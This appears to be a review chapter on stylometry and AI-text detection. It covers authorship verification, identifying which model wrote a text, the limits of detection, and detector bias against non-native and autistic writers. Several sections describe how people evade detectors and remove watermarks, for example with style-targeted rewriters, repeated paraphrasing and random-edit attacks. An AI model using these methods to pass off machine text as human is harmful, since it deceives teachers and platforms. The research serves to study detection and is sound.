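A list of candidates helps even a very capable system. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify the writer of each of 2,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It named the right person for 55% of the reviews without a list, and for 76% when given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. About one review in six came from someone not on the list, so choosing from it could only produce a wrong name for those reviews.

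A teacher who suspects only one student has a different problem, called authorship verification. With no second suspect like Ben for comparison, the analyst has to decide how small a Delta is small enough to attribute the essay to Ana. That depends on how much Ana's own essays differ from one another and how much other students' essays differ from hers. If Ana's essays usually score about 0.4 against each other and her classmates' rarely score below 1.0 against hers, a Delta of 0.47 is good evidence that she wrote the disputed essay. If half the class scores about 0.5 against her essays, the same Delta is hardly evidence at all.

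### Recognising machine text by a few habits

A few simple counts can separate unedited machine text from human text fairly well. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features, including punctuation, sentence length and readability, in about 45,000 texts by people and eight open-weight models. A linear classifier was right 92% of the time on a balanced mix. The two most useful features across models and genres were lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, and entropy, which measures how evenly the text uses those words. Machine texts scored higher on both.

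Accuracy was above 92% for seven of the eight models, but 79% for the largest, GPT-OSS 120B, and 79% in a smaller test on GPT-5.4-mini. If errors are equally likely on human and machine texts, a classifier with 92% accuracy would catch 92 of the 100 machine-written essays in the earlier class of 1,000 and wrongly flag 72 honest students. At 79% accuracy, it would catch 79 and wrongly flag about 190. The best commercial detectors are far more accurate on unedited text, so the advantage of the 14 features is that an accused student can check them.

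Stylometry works better within a narrow genre. In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) used grammar, punctuation and word sequences to classify ten-sentence encyclopaedia summaries. Their classifiers were between 79% and 100% accurate in two-way comparisons, and 98% accurate at telling GPT-4 from Wikipedia. They claim success only for a well-defined type of text. In *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, O'Sullivan applied Delta to short stories by people and by three models, and the human and machine stories also formed distinct groups. But Mikros cites a Japanese study in which OpenAI's o1 wrote more like people than the earlier GPT-4o did, so results on old models may overstate how well the method works on newer ones.

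Shan and colleagues also had three models edit 1,000 human texts, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to paraphrasing. The clearest change was a smaller share of content words. Entropy fell slightly, whereas it would have risen if editing had made the texts more like machine text. The 14 features separated edited human text from fully machine-written text with an AUROC of 0.98, but from the unedited originals with only 0.80. A neural network trained to detect editing scored 0.97 at separating edited texts from the originals. A stylometric test is therefore better at showing that a polished essay began as human writing than at showing that a model polished it.

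### Naming the model

Each chatbot's default output has its own style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) coins the word "aidiolect" for it, after "idiolect", a person's individual way of using language. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (October 2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues tested which parts of the style survive rewriting. They gave 799 open-ended prompts to models from eight families and trained classifiers to identify the source. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The last column shows the classifiers' accuracy after a language model fully paraphrased the text and the formatting, capitals, punctuation, and opening and closing words were removed.

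| Evidence the classifier used | Original text | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | 52% | 48% | 23% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 61% | 53% | 42% |
| Words and character sequences | 80% | 68% | 54% |
| All of these, plus an embedding of the meaning | 81% | 72% | 56% |

Accuracy on paraphrased and stripped text rose with length. With 50 words, it was about 22% for words from the start or middle of an answer and 27% for words from the end. With the whole answer, it reached about 50%. Accuracy also varied by task. On a separate set of prompts, the classifier identified the right model for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but for only 36% of answers in which the model had rewritten a text. A model that rewrites an existing text, such as a cover letter, has fewer choices to make and so leaves less of its own style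 in the result.

A classifier that must pick one of eight model families will pick one even when the text comes from a ninth. Desai and colleagues instead asked frontier models which model had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. Stylometry in the strict sense counts features of a text, which this method doesn't do, but the models justified their answers with habits of style such as spaced dashes or hedged claims. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and for 35% of texts from eight other developers. It identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

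Some of the errors were systematic. The three best models in the test each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. Style is therefore weak evidence that someone used a particular company's model, because another company's model may have learned to write the same way.

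### Comparing a text with the person's earlier writing

Verification has an advantage over general detectors because it compares a writer with herself. Someone who writes plain, regular English should match her own earlier essays. The analyst needs enough text that the person certainly wrote, in the same genre, from about the same time, and without other people's editing. Few collections of a person's writing meet all these conditions. A student may have handed in lab reports and forum posts but never an essay, and some of the earlier work may itself have come from a chatbot. Supervised writing rules out chatbot use, but people write differently in a timed exam than at home over two weeks.

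Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, tested authorship verification on student work. They merged each student's known texts into one profile and measured how far a new text departed from it. The three collections were essays by Swedish learners of English (about 840 words each), answers from University of Melbourne students (about 106 words) and software-engineering reports (about 1,000 words). To imitate cheating, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the same questions as the Melbourne students, and in one test they told it to copy a student's style. They report that the method could detect the discrepancies.

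The two Melbourne tests had only 20 and 18 cases, about half of them genuine student work. Even if the method cleared all ten genuine texts in a test, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 26%. Tests this small don't provide enough evidence to responsibly accuse a student.

A person's style also changes for innocent reasons. Students are still learning to write, so a second-year essay should differ from a first-year one. Topic, genre, a helpful friend, a journal's copy-editor or software can change the counts. In the editing tests by Shan and colleagues, the average fall in the share of content words was 3.1 times the standard deviation of the changes, so nearly every edited text must have shifted in the same direction. If a student has a model tidy only one essay, that essay will therefore move away from her usual profile. A mismatch alone cannot show whether the cause was a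 chatbot, a ghostwriter, a grammar tool or good teaching.

### Writers who disguise their style

Most stylometric methods assume that nobody is trying to mislead the analysis. In the three-word test, if Ana cuts four of the eight uses of "but" from every thousand words and adds eight of "the", Delta rises to 0.80 for her and falls to 0.60 for Ben, so the text is now attributed to Ben. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey, cites a study of the Federalist Papers in which altering 14 words per thousand was enough to change a standard method's attribution.

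Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt, who named this kind of deception "adversarial stylometry" in 2012, showed that it takes no expertise. Amateurs wrote passages in which they either hid their own style or imitated another author's. According to *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022), the precision of attribution among forty possible authors fell from over 80% to under 10%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Only one of the attribution methods stayed above chance, and imitators got programs to attribute their passages to the author they were copying, according to *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019).

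People who disguised their style tended to write shorter sentences and use simpler words. A later program correctly classified five of six deceptive texts and 22 of 28 honest ones, but it mistook the other six honest texts for deceptive ones, which is far too many to support an accusation. Perplexity detectors also tend to mistake simple wording for machine text, so they may flag a person who writes plainly to stay anonymous.

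Software can also disguise an author's style. Several automatic tools choose their changes by querying the classifier they want to fool. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) criticises this assumption of access because an anonymous writer rarely knows which classifier an opponent will use. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite human texts so that the author would be harder to recognise. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon named the writers of about 41% of a set of private peer reviews before the rewriting and about 15% after it. For Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 17% to 10%. A paraphrase keeps the facts and opinions, which can identify someone even when the style is gone.

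Models are worse at copying a particular person. Mikros found that GPT-4o's imitations of a literary author resembled one another but could be distinguished from the author's real work. Models may do better with people who are familiar to them. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. For familiar users whom it could already recognise, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the intended person in 45% of cases. Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool other readers or programs.

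### Machine text tuned to escape detectors

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, asked whether text that fools ordinary detectors also loses its style. Their detector, StyleDetect, uses a neural network that learned from human authors to place texts by the same writer close together, whatever the topic. It compares a new text with 100 examples of machine writing. These are its AUROCs on Reddit comments beside those of two perplexity-based detectors:

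| Change to the machine text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Rewriting in a person's style by TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

In a separate test, the researchers tuned models to write text that Fast-DetectGPT would rate as human. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, while StyleDetect's went from 0.97 to 0.96. Tuning the models against StyleDetect itself worked no better. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that people have individual styles rather than one general human style, so moving a model away from machine style doesn't make it write like a person.

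TinyStyler, a small program that copies the style of sample texts, weakened StyleDetect the most. But its rewriting also left its own statistical traces, which made the text easier for the other two detectors to catch.

Part of StyleDetect's lead comes from its 100 examples, which were written by the untuned versions of the same models. The other detectors had no examples. A control that used the same examples but compared meaning instead of style had an average AUROC of 0.73 across the attacks, against 0.95 for StyleDetect, so style accounts for most of the advantage. However, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.89 may still have a poor detection rate at a strict threshold.

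The researchers then built an attack that targets style. They trained a language model to turn machine paraphrases back into the wording of particular Reddit users, using samples of each user's comments. They tuned the model further against a classifier trained to spot its output, and ran each text through the model three times. On single Reddit comments, none of the nine detectors they tried could reliably separate the results from human writing, and the three versions of StyleDetect did no better than the rest. The rewritten texts kept their meaning reasonably well, with a similarity of 0.85 to the originals. Rewriting one text took under six seconds on one graphics processor.

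*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a similar result from tuning the models that write the text. Detectors lost 5 to 35 percentage points on average after the models' style shifted, and one classifier's detection rate at a 5% FPR fell from 99% to below 20%. Style measures are thus more reliable than perplexity against ordinary paraphrasing and attacks aimed at other detectors. They have no special protection against attacks aimed at style, and most of their good results come from tests that didn't include such attacks.

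Rivera Soto and colleagues could detect rewritten text again when they averaged the scores of several texts from the same source. Their rewriter, trained only on Reddit comments, was detectable from five blog posts but stayed hard to detect on Reddit with up to 50 comments. They recommend judging a student or an account on several pieces of writing instead of one, and point out that schools and platforms usually have these already. The method works only if the same source wrote all the pieces. If a student used a rewriter for one essay out of ten, averaging would either hide that essay or, if it scored high enough, cast suspicion on all ten.

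## Whether enough rewriting can always defeat detection

The attacks described so far beat particular detectors, so a better detector might still have caught the rewritten text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) that even the best possible detector must fail once machine text is similar enough to human text. Researchers dispute how similar the two kinds of text are, or will become, but not the theorem itself.

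### The total-variation bound

The theorem measures similarity by total variation distance, or TV. For any collection of texts, such as all essays that contain the word "delve", a language model and human writers each have some probability of producing a text in it. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all collections. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if there is no text that both could produce.

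The texts that a detector flags are also a collection. The detection rate is the probability that a machine text falls into it, and the FPR is the probability that a human text does, so the two rates can differ by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ FPR + TV

AUROC is the average detection rate over every FPR from 0 to 1. Averaging this ceiling, with the detection rate capped at 100%, gives the theorem:

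AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68 (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02). At a 1% FPR, it can catch at most 21% of machine texts. In the earlier class of 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, that means at most 21 correct flags alongside 9 false ones. Catching 90% at a 1% FPR requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means that human and machine texts hardly overlap.

By the same inequality, any detector's results set a minimum for TV. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, Pangram caught nearly all the machine passages and flagged no human ones, so TV for those passages was probably about 0.97 or more. Unedited text from 2025 chatbots was therefore far from the range in which the theorem rules out detection. A low detection rate is much weaker evidence about TV. If rewriting cuts a detector's rate to 5%, the texts may have become almost identical to human writing, or the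 detector may be measuring the wrong features.

### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested how far repeated rewriting can go. DIPPER or the chatbot Llama-2-7B rewrote a passage of about 300 tokens, then rewrote the result, for up to five rounds. On green-list text from OPT-13B, an open model, DIPPER lowered the watermark's detection rate at 1% FPR from 99.8% to 80.7% after one round and to below 20% after five. In another test, Llama-2-7B rewrote text by the larger Llama-2-13B, again with every detector at a 1% FPR:

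| Detector | Unedited | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark that changes only the randomness | 98.8% | 53.2% | 26.4% |
| Plain log probability | 99.2% | 65.2% | 47.6% |
| DetectGPT | 61.2% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier | 64.8% | 60.0% | 52.4% |
| MAGE classifier | 45.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

The trained classifiers' performance fell least, possibly because their training data included human news articles from the same collection as the test data. The accuracy of searching a provider's stored answers, the defence Krishna and colleagues proposed, fell from 100% to below 60% after five rounds of paraphrasing with DIPPER.

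Five rounds of paraphrasing take about 36 seconds per passage, but they damage the text. Crowd workers rated the rewrites of 20 passages on a scale of 1 to 5. For DIPPER, 89% of the ratings for grammar and quality were 4 or 5. Only 70% of the ratings for preserving the content were that high, and 61% after the fifth round. Even a 4 allowed changes to minor factual details, and a 3 meant that the rewrite differed significantly from the original. Sadasivan and colleagues call the loss slight. That is fair for spam, where nobody checks the details, but a careful student would have to reread and correct the essay before handing it in.

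### Small differences add up

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small difference between human and machine text becomes easier to detect as the amount of text grows. Suppose that a habit of phrasing appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of people's, independently in each sentence. Based on this habit alone, the TV between human and machine text is 0.2 for a single sentence. If a detector flags 25-sentence essays in which at least 17 sentences show the habit, it has an FPR of 0.4% and catches 27% of machine texts. With 100 sentences and a threshold of 52, the FPR is about 1% and the detector catches 96%.

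As with watermarks, halving the signal quadruples the length needed:

| Model's sentences with the habit | People's sentences with the habit | TV per sentence | Sentences needed to catch about 95% at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 100 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 400 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.02 | 10,000 |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove the general rule that the amount of text needed for detection grows as 1/TV², so detection is possible in principle unless TV is zero. In their test, a simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs of texts from the same source. If the scores were normally distributed, doubling the text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so the classifier probably also benefited from the many extra training examples that pairing creates.

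A platform investigating a suspected bot may have thousands of sentences from one account, and a publisher has a whole book manuscript, but a 500-word essay has only about 25 sentences.

In practice, detection needs even more text than the table shows. Sentences on one topic resemble each other, so each new one adds less evidence than an independent sentence would. Models also write sentences that anyone might write, such as "Thank you for your letter". Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* that if a share α of a machine text is indistinguishable from human writing, the main term in the number of sentences needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − α)². This roughly doubles the term when α is 30% and quadruples it when α is 50%.

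### When the writer is unknown

More text can make a false accusation more likely if the detector compares a writer with the wrong people. Suppose a student uses the habit in 55% of her sentences, while the average person uses it in 40%. With the thresholds above, the detector wrongly flags 13% of her 25-sentence essays and 76% of her 100-sentence ones. Schnell (2026) stresses in *Who Wrote This?* that human writing has no single distribution, because genre, age, education and personal habit all change it. The calculation in the table, however, treats human writing as one known source.

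Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a limit from this variety that would hold even if models never improved. If a fraction f of students write within a distance δ of the model, a detector with detection rate β has an average FPR of at least f × (β − δ). For example, if 10% of students are within 0.05 of the model and the detection rate is 80%, the average FPR is at least 7.5%. If a school requires an FPR of at most 1% for every student, and one student is at a distance of 0.05, it can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

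Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and the audits suggest that such writers are rarer, at least in some genres. Pangram's record on Jabarian and Imas's passages implies that fewer than about 0.2% of those texts came from people who write so much like the models tested. But the passages included no student essays, and constrained assignments should make students' writing more like the models'. Garland recommends collecting other evidence besides the finished text, such as drafts, an oral defence or a profile of the student's earlier writing. A profile would show that the student in the example has always had the habit in 55% of her sentences.

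### Removing a watermark by random edits

A watermark can make a model's text very different from human text, so the TV bound alone doesn't limit its detection before anyone rewrites the text. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a separate result about removing it. They call a watermark weak if it only has to survive specified changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without clearly damaging the text. Strong watermarks are impossible, they show, if the attacker has two tools:

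- A judge of quality, which can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt.
- A source of random edits, which keeps the quality reasonably often and can, over many steps, reach any other good answer.

The attacker replaces a few words at random, keeps the change if the judge rates the text at least as good as the original, and repeats. None of these steps depends on the secret key. After enough repetitions, the text is in effect a random draw from all the good answers, so the detector flags it no more often than it flags unmarked text. The result need not mean the same as the original, since a cheating student only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

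Zhang and colleagues tried this on 200-token news texts from Llama-2-7B, using a much weaker model to make the edits. The average z-score of Kirchenbauer's green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, well below the threshold of 4 in the earlier example, and scores for two other text watermarks fell similarly. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the edited ones. When the weak model wrote the texts alone, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version in all 40 comparisons, so the judge was essential to the attack.

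### Do the two assumptions hold?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions. They took two answers to the same prompt and edited one with up to 1,000 word replacements or 100 rewrites of the whole document. They then asked language models which answer the edited text came from. The models identified the source in all 4,555 tests, after stronger models retried the cases that weaker ones missed. The edits had therefore not erased the influence of the starting text. Small edits may never reach some good answers. For example, an attacker turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* would have to go through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject.

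The judges were also unreliable. The best one had an F1 of 0.77 on 795 edits that people had rated. With a cheaper judge, the attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, averaged over three watermarks and seven ways of editing. Human reviewers found that only about 40% of the successful rewrites they checked had kept their quality, which reduces the success rate to about 10%.

The tracing test is weaker evidence for watermarks than it seems, because an ordinary paraphrase can remove a text's watermark and keep its plot. The 10% average also combines very different results. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed SIR, a watermark based on the meaning of the preceding words, in 75% of cases, or 49% after the quality review. Replacing single words never removed another watermark, Adaptive.

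Both studies deliberately gave the attacker weaker tools than the model that wrote the text. Someone with a good chatbot that doesn't watermark its output doesn't need thousands of random edits, because a single paraphrase can keep many watermarked texts from being detected. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping machine text out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

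### Whether better models write more like people

Researchers still disagree about whether machine text will stay detectable, according to *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025). Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text to shrink as models improve. They compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and the estimated TV fell as the models grew. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This discards most of the differences between texts, so the true distances are probably larger and may not have fallen in the same way.

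*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect convergence, which is that training on human text aims to minimise the difference between the model's output and that text. But this describes only the first stage of training, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it gets. Companies then train the model to follow instructions, which seems to give chatbots much of their recognisable style. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rated text by base models as far more human than text by instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall, and the oldest base model, davinci-002, did well on a measure where most others failed.

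Newer chatbots are somewhat harder to detect, but detectors have improved too. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) asked general-purpose language models to classify texts from several generations of models. Averaged over all the detectors, accuracy was 80% on text by Llama 3.3 70B and 73% on text by Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of detector mattered much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 99.2% of the time, while the older Qwen2-72B was right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. If an old detector does badly on new text, the cause may be the detector rather than a smaller TV.

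Machine text is also more uniform than human text. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) measured distances between texts in a neural network's representation of them. In a collection of unedited texts, the average distance was 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts and 1.60 between a machine text and a human one. In a collection that included edited texts, the distance between machine and human texts was 0.79, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

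A determined user can avoid a chatbot's default style by training an open model further on the kind of writing they want to imitate. *When Detection Fails* (2025) did this with social-media posts, and people were only slightly better than chance at telling the model's posts from real ones. A single post is also far too short for small differences to add up.

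## False positives among non-native writers and in edited human prose

Detectors sometimes score human prose as machine text. The claim that this happens with prose by learners of English rests mainly on one experiment. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on two sets of human essays in March 2023. One set held 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. All dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The other set held 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old).

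On average, the seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the 91 TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged the essay would have wrongly accused nearly every TOEFL writer.

Suppose a detector with these average rates also caught every machine-written essay. In the earlier class of 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, it would wrongly flag about 47 honest students if the class wrote like the American pupils and about 551 if it wrote like the TOEFL candidates. In the latter case, 85% of the flags would be false.

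### Changing only the vocabulary

Liang and colleagues suspected that vocabulary was the cause. English learners tend to use a smaller range of words and simpler grammar, which gives their sentences lower perplexity, meaning a language model can predict them more easily. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. To test the idea, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's and to simplify the word choices in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

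| Essays | Flagged as written | Flagged after ChatGPT changed the words |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American eighth grade, vocabulary simplified | 5.2% | 56.7% |

ChatGPT rewrote both sets, so both contained some machine wording afterwards. Detectors then flagged one set less often and the other far more often, which is good evidence that vocabulary affects their results. Liang and colleagues point out the absurd consequence that an honest learner may need to use a chatbot to keep her writing from being flagged as machine-generated. Cheats can also use a chatbot to avoid detection. When the researchers told ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in literary language, the detectors' best detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

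Professional researchers show a weaker form of the pattern. Among 1,574 papers accepted to the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2023, all submitted before ChatGPT's release, abstracts had lower perplexity if the authors worked in countries where English is not the native language. The difference remained after adjusting for the papers' review scores, but it is probably small, since the p-value was only about 0.03 in a sample that large.

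The two groups of essay writers differed in age, country and task as well as in native language, and a larger sample would not fix this problem. Anyone who answers a set exam question in the expected form may write predictably, including a native speaker. The vocabulary experiment avoids the problem because it compares each essay with an edited version of itself, but it can't show how much of the original gap came from the writers' English and how much from the exam.

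### The same detectors today

The seven detectors were Originality.ai, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and the online version of OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text. Most used GPT-2 internally. They did not include Pangram or Turnitin, the plagiarism-checking company that has supplied its detector to many universities.

GPTZero has since replaced its perplexity score with a trained network, and both it and Originality.ai had low false-positive rates in the recent audits. OpenAI's 2019 detector is unchanged, and anyone can download it. Liang (2026) presents the 2023 results again, without testing newer detectors, in the doctoral dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*.

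The 61% figure therefore describes a group of free and commercial tools as they were in one week of March 2023, and it can't be taken as the error rate of a current product. The recent audits by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI don't provide a newer figure, because neither included essays by learners of English.

### Studies that found little or no bias

Turnitin objected at the time that the 91 essays were too few and, at under 150 words, too short. It reported no bias against non-native writers in its own detector on larger collections of longer texts. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, weighed this reply against the original study and concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that detectors were biased. Ardito still opposes the use of detectors in universities, and adds that bias would not be surprising in any program that measures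 perplexity.

In Turnitin's test of its own product, the difference in false positives between native and non-native writers disappeared only in texts that met the company's 300-word minimum, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. This implies that non-native writers did fare worse on shorter texts, which would include many exam answers and forum posts.

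Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a much larger collection of essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They built detectors from linguistic features and perplexity that identified ChatGPT's essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. A developer with thousands of human essays from the same exam can train a detector on them, including those by non-native speakers. A school that buys a general product usually can't do this.

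*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) provides contrary evidence from Czech. It measures the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, in essays by learners and native speakers of Czech and in the two English collections from the 2023 study. A perplexity detector is more likely to classify a text as machine-written when this number is lower.

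| Language | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English (TOEFL candidates; American eighth-graders) | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech (learners; school pupils) | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech (advanced learners; pupils aged 16 to 18) | 2.97 | 2.85 |

The English gap also appears with a newer scoring model than GPT-2, but in Czech the gap is reversed. The researchers think a learner's small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while grammatical errors make it less so, because a wrong ending turns a likely word into an unlikely string of tokens. Czech has many more endings to get wrong. As learners improve, they make fewer errors, and their average score falls from 3.48 to 2.97, closer to the range of machine text. If this is right, the learners most at risk of being falsely flagged by a perplexity detector are those who have a small vocabulary but make few mistakes.

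Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector: a simple word-count classifier, a trained neural network and a commercial multilingual product. The word-count classifier wrongly flagged 8.7% of 450 essays by learners and 6.2% of 450 essays by native-speaking pupils. This difference could be due to chance, but the data also fit a true gap of up to about six percentage points. Genre had a much larger effect, as the same classifier flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

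Other work still finds the bias in English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 systems labelled learners' essays as machine-written more often than other essays. Kirichenko also suggests that part of any gap between groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. Rigid tasks and templates push any writer's prose towards stock wording, and learners may face them more often.

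Researchers also dispute whether developers can train the bias away. Al Ali and colleagues report that current detectors work well without relying on perplexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors mostly pick up the same signal as perplexity scores. It reports that a simple classifier on top of a model with no training in detection did at least as well as Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings. If so, detectors need the same property that puts some writers at a disadvantage, and removing the bias would also remove the ability to detect machine text. The near-zero error rates of the best commercial products suggest that this conflict is mild for most human writing, but published tests of those products provide little evidence about the writers it would affect most.

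### Race and autism

*BAID* (2025), a bias benchmark, tests four openly available detectors on human texts grouped by the writer's race, gender, economic background and other traits. Desklib recognised 86% of white writers' texts as human, 87% of African American writers' and 85% of Hispanic writers', while RADAR recognised 65% or 66% for each of these groups. American Indian writers had the lowest figure with all four detectors. Desklib recognised only 65% of their texts, so it wrongly flagged 35%, against 14% for white writers. The choice of detector made a larger difference than race, as E5 recognised only 21% of white writers' texts.

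In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. BAID's four detectors did not flag African American writers more often than white ones. Schools may use other detectors that do, but the disparity could also arise earlier, when teachers decide whose essays to check.

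Chambers and Kelley tested a claim that had circulated only as anecdote, that detectors flag autistic people's writing more often. One professor accused of sending AI-written emails attributed the accusation to being autistic, and an autistic student said her formulaic style had led to a similar accusation. The researchers collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar kinds of post, and ran them through OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because the posts differed in length, the researchers repeated the test on posts of exactly 300 words, and the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

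The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about five extra false flags in 1,000 texts. The result comes from a single 2019 detector and casual posts, and the forum is the only evidence that a writer is autistic. Chambers and Kelley note that the general forums must include undiagnosed autistic people, which would hide part of a real difference. Differences in topic between the forums could also have created the observed difference. Perplexity doesn't explain the result, because the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable. No one has tested whether a commercial detector treats autistic students' essays differently.

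### What a professional editor does to the score

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares two versions of the same documents, which avoids the doubt about what else differs when groups of people are compared. Its data are 135,389 documents that non-native writers sent to the editing company Wordvice between 2018 and 2025, each paired with the version that a native-speaking editor returned. About half were academic texts and more than a third were for admissions applications. In the median document, deletions and additions together came to 17.5% of the original length. Company rules forbid machine rewriting and let editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation.

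The researchers scored both versions with 13 publicly available detectors. They treat documents from 2018 to 2022 as free of AI, so any flag on those documents counts as a false positive. The table covers seven of the 13 detectors.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
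| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Across all 13 detectors, false-positive rates ranged from nearly 0% to 100%. This range deserves the least weight of the paper's figures because Park and colleagues used every detector off the shelf, without fitting any threshold to human texts. They used a formula to convert each raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5.

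For average log probability, the formula flags a text whenever the average surprise per token is below 5. No group in the Czech study, native or not, averaged above 3.5, so almost any competent prose would be flagged. For Fast-DetectGPT, the cut-off is a score of zero, which is about where human passages scored in its developers' own tests. The researchers acknowledge that other thresholds would give other rates. The paper also gives two sets of rates for the same years, with RADAR's at 75.8% in the fuller results and 88.3% in the main text.

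Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which measure how predictable a text is, flagged more documents after editing. This fits the Czech explanation, since an editor removes the errors that had made a learner's prose hard to predict. MAGE, which learned from labelled examples, flagged fewer. Among the 57,207 most heavily edited documents, it flagged 25% of the originals and 9% of the edited versions. Paying for editing may therefore make one detector more likely to flag an author and another less likely. The change in flags depends on the threshold, contrary to what Park and colleagues say, since a detector that already flags 99.6% of the originals has almost no room to flag more.

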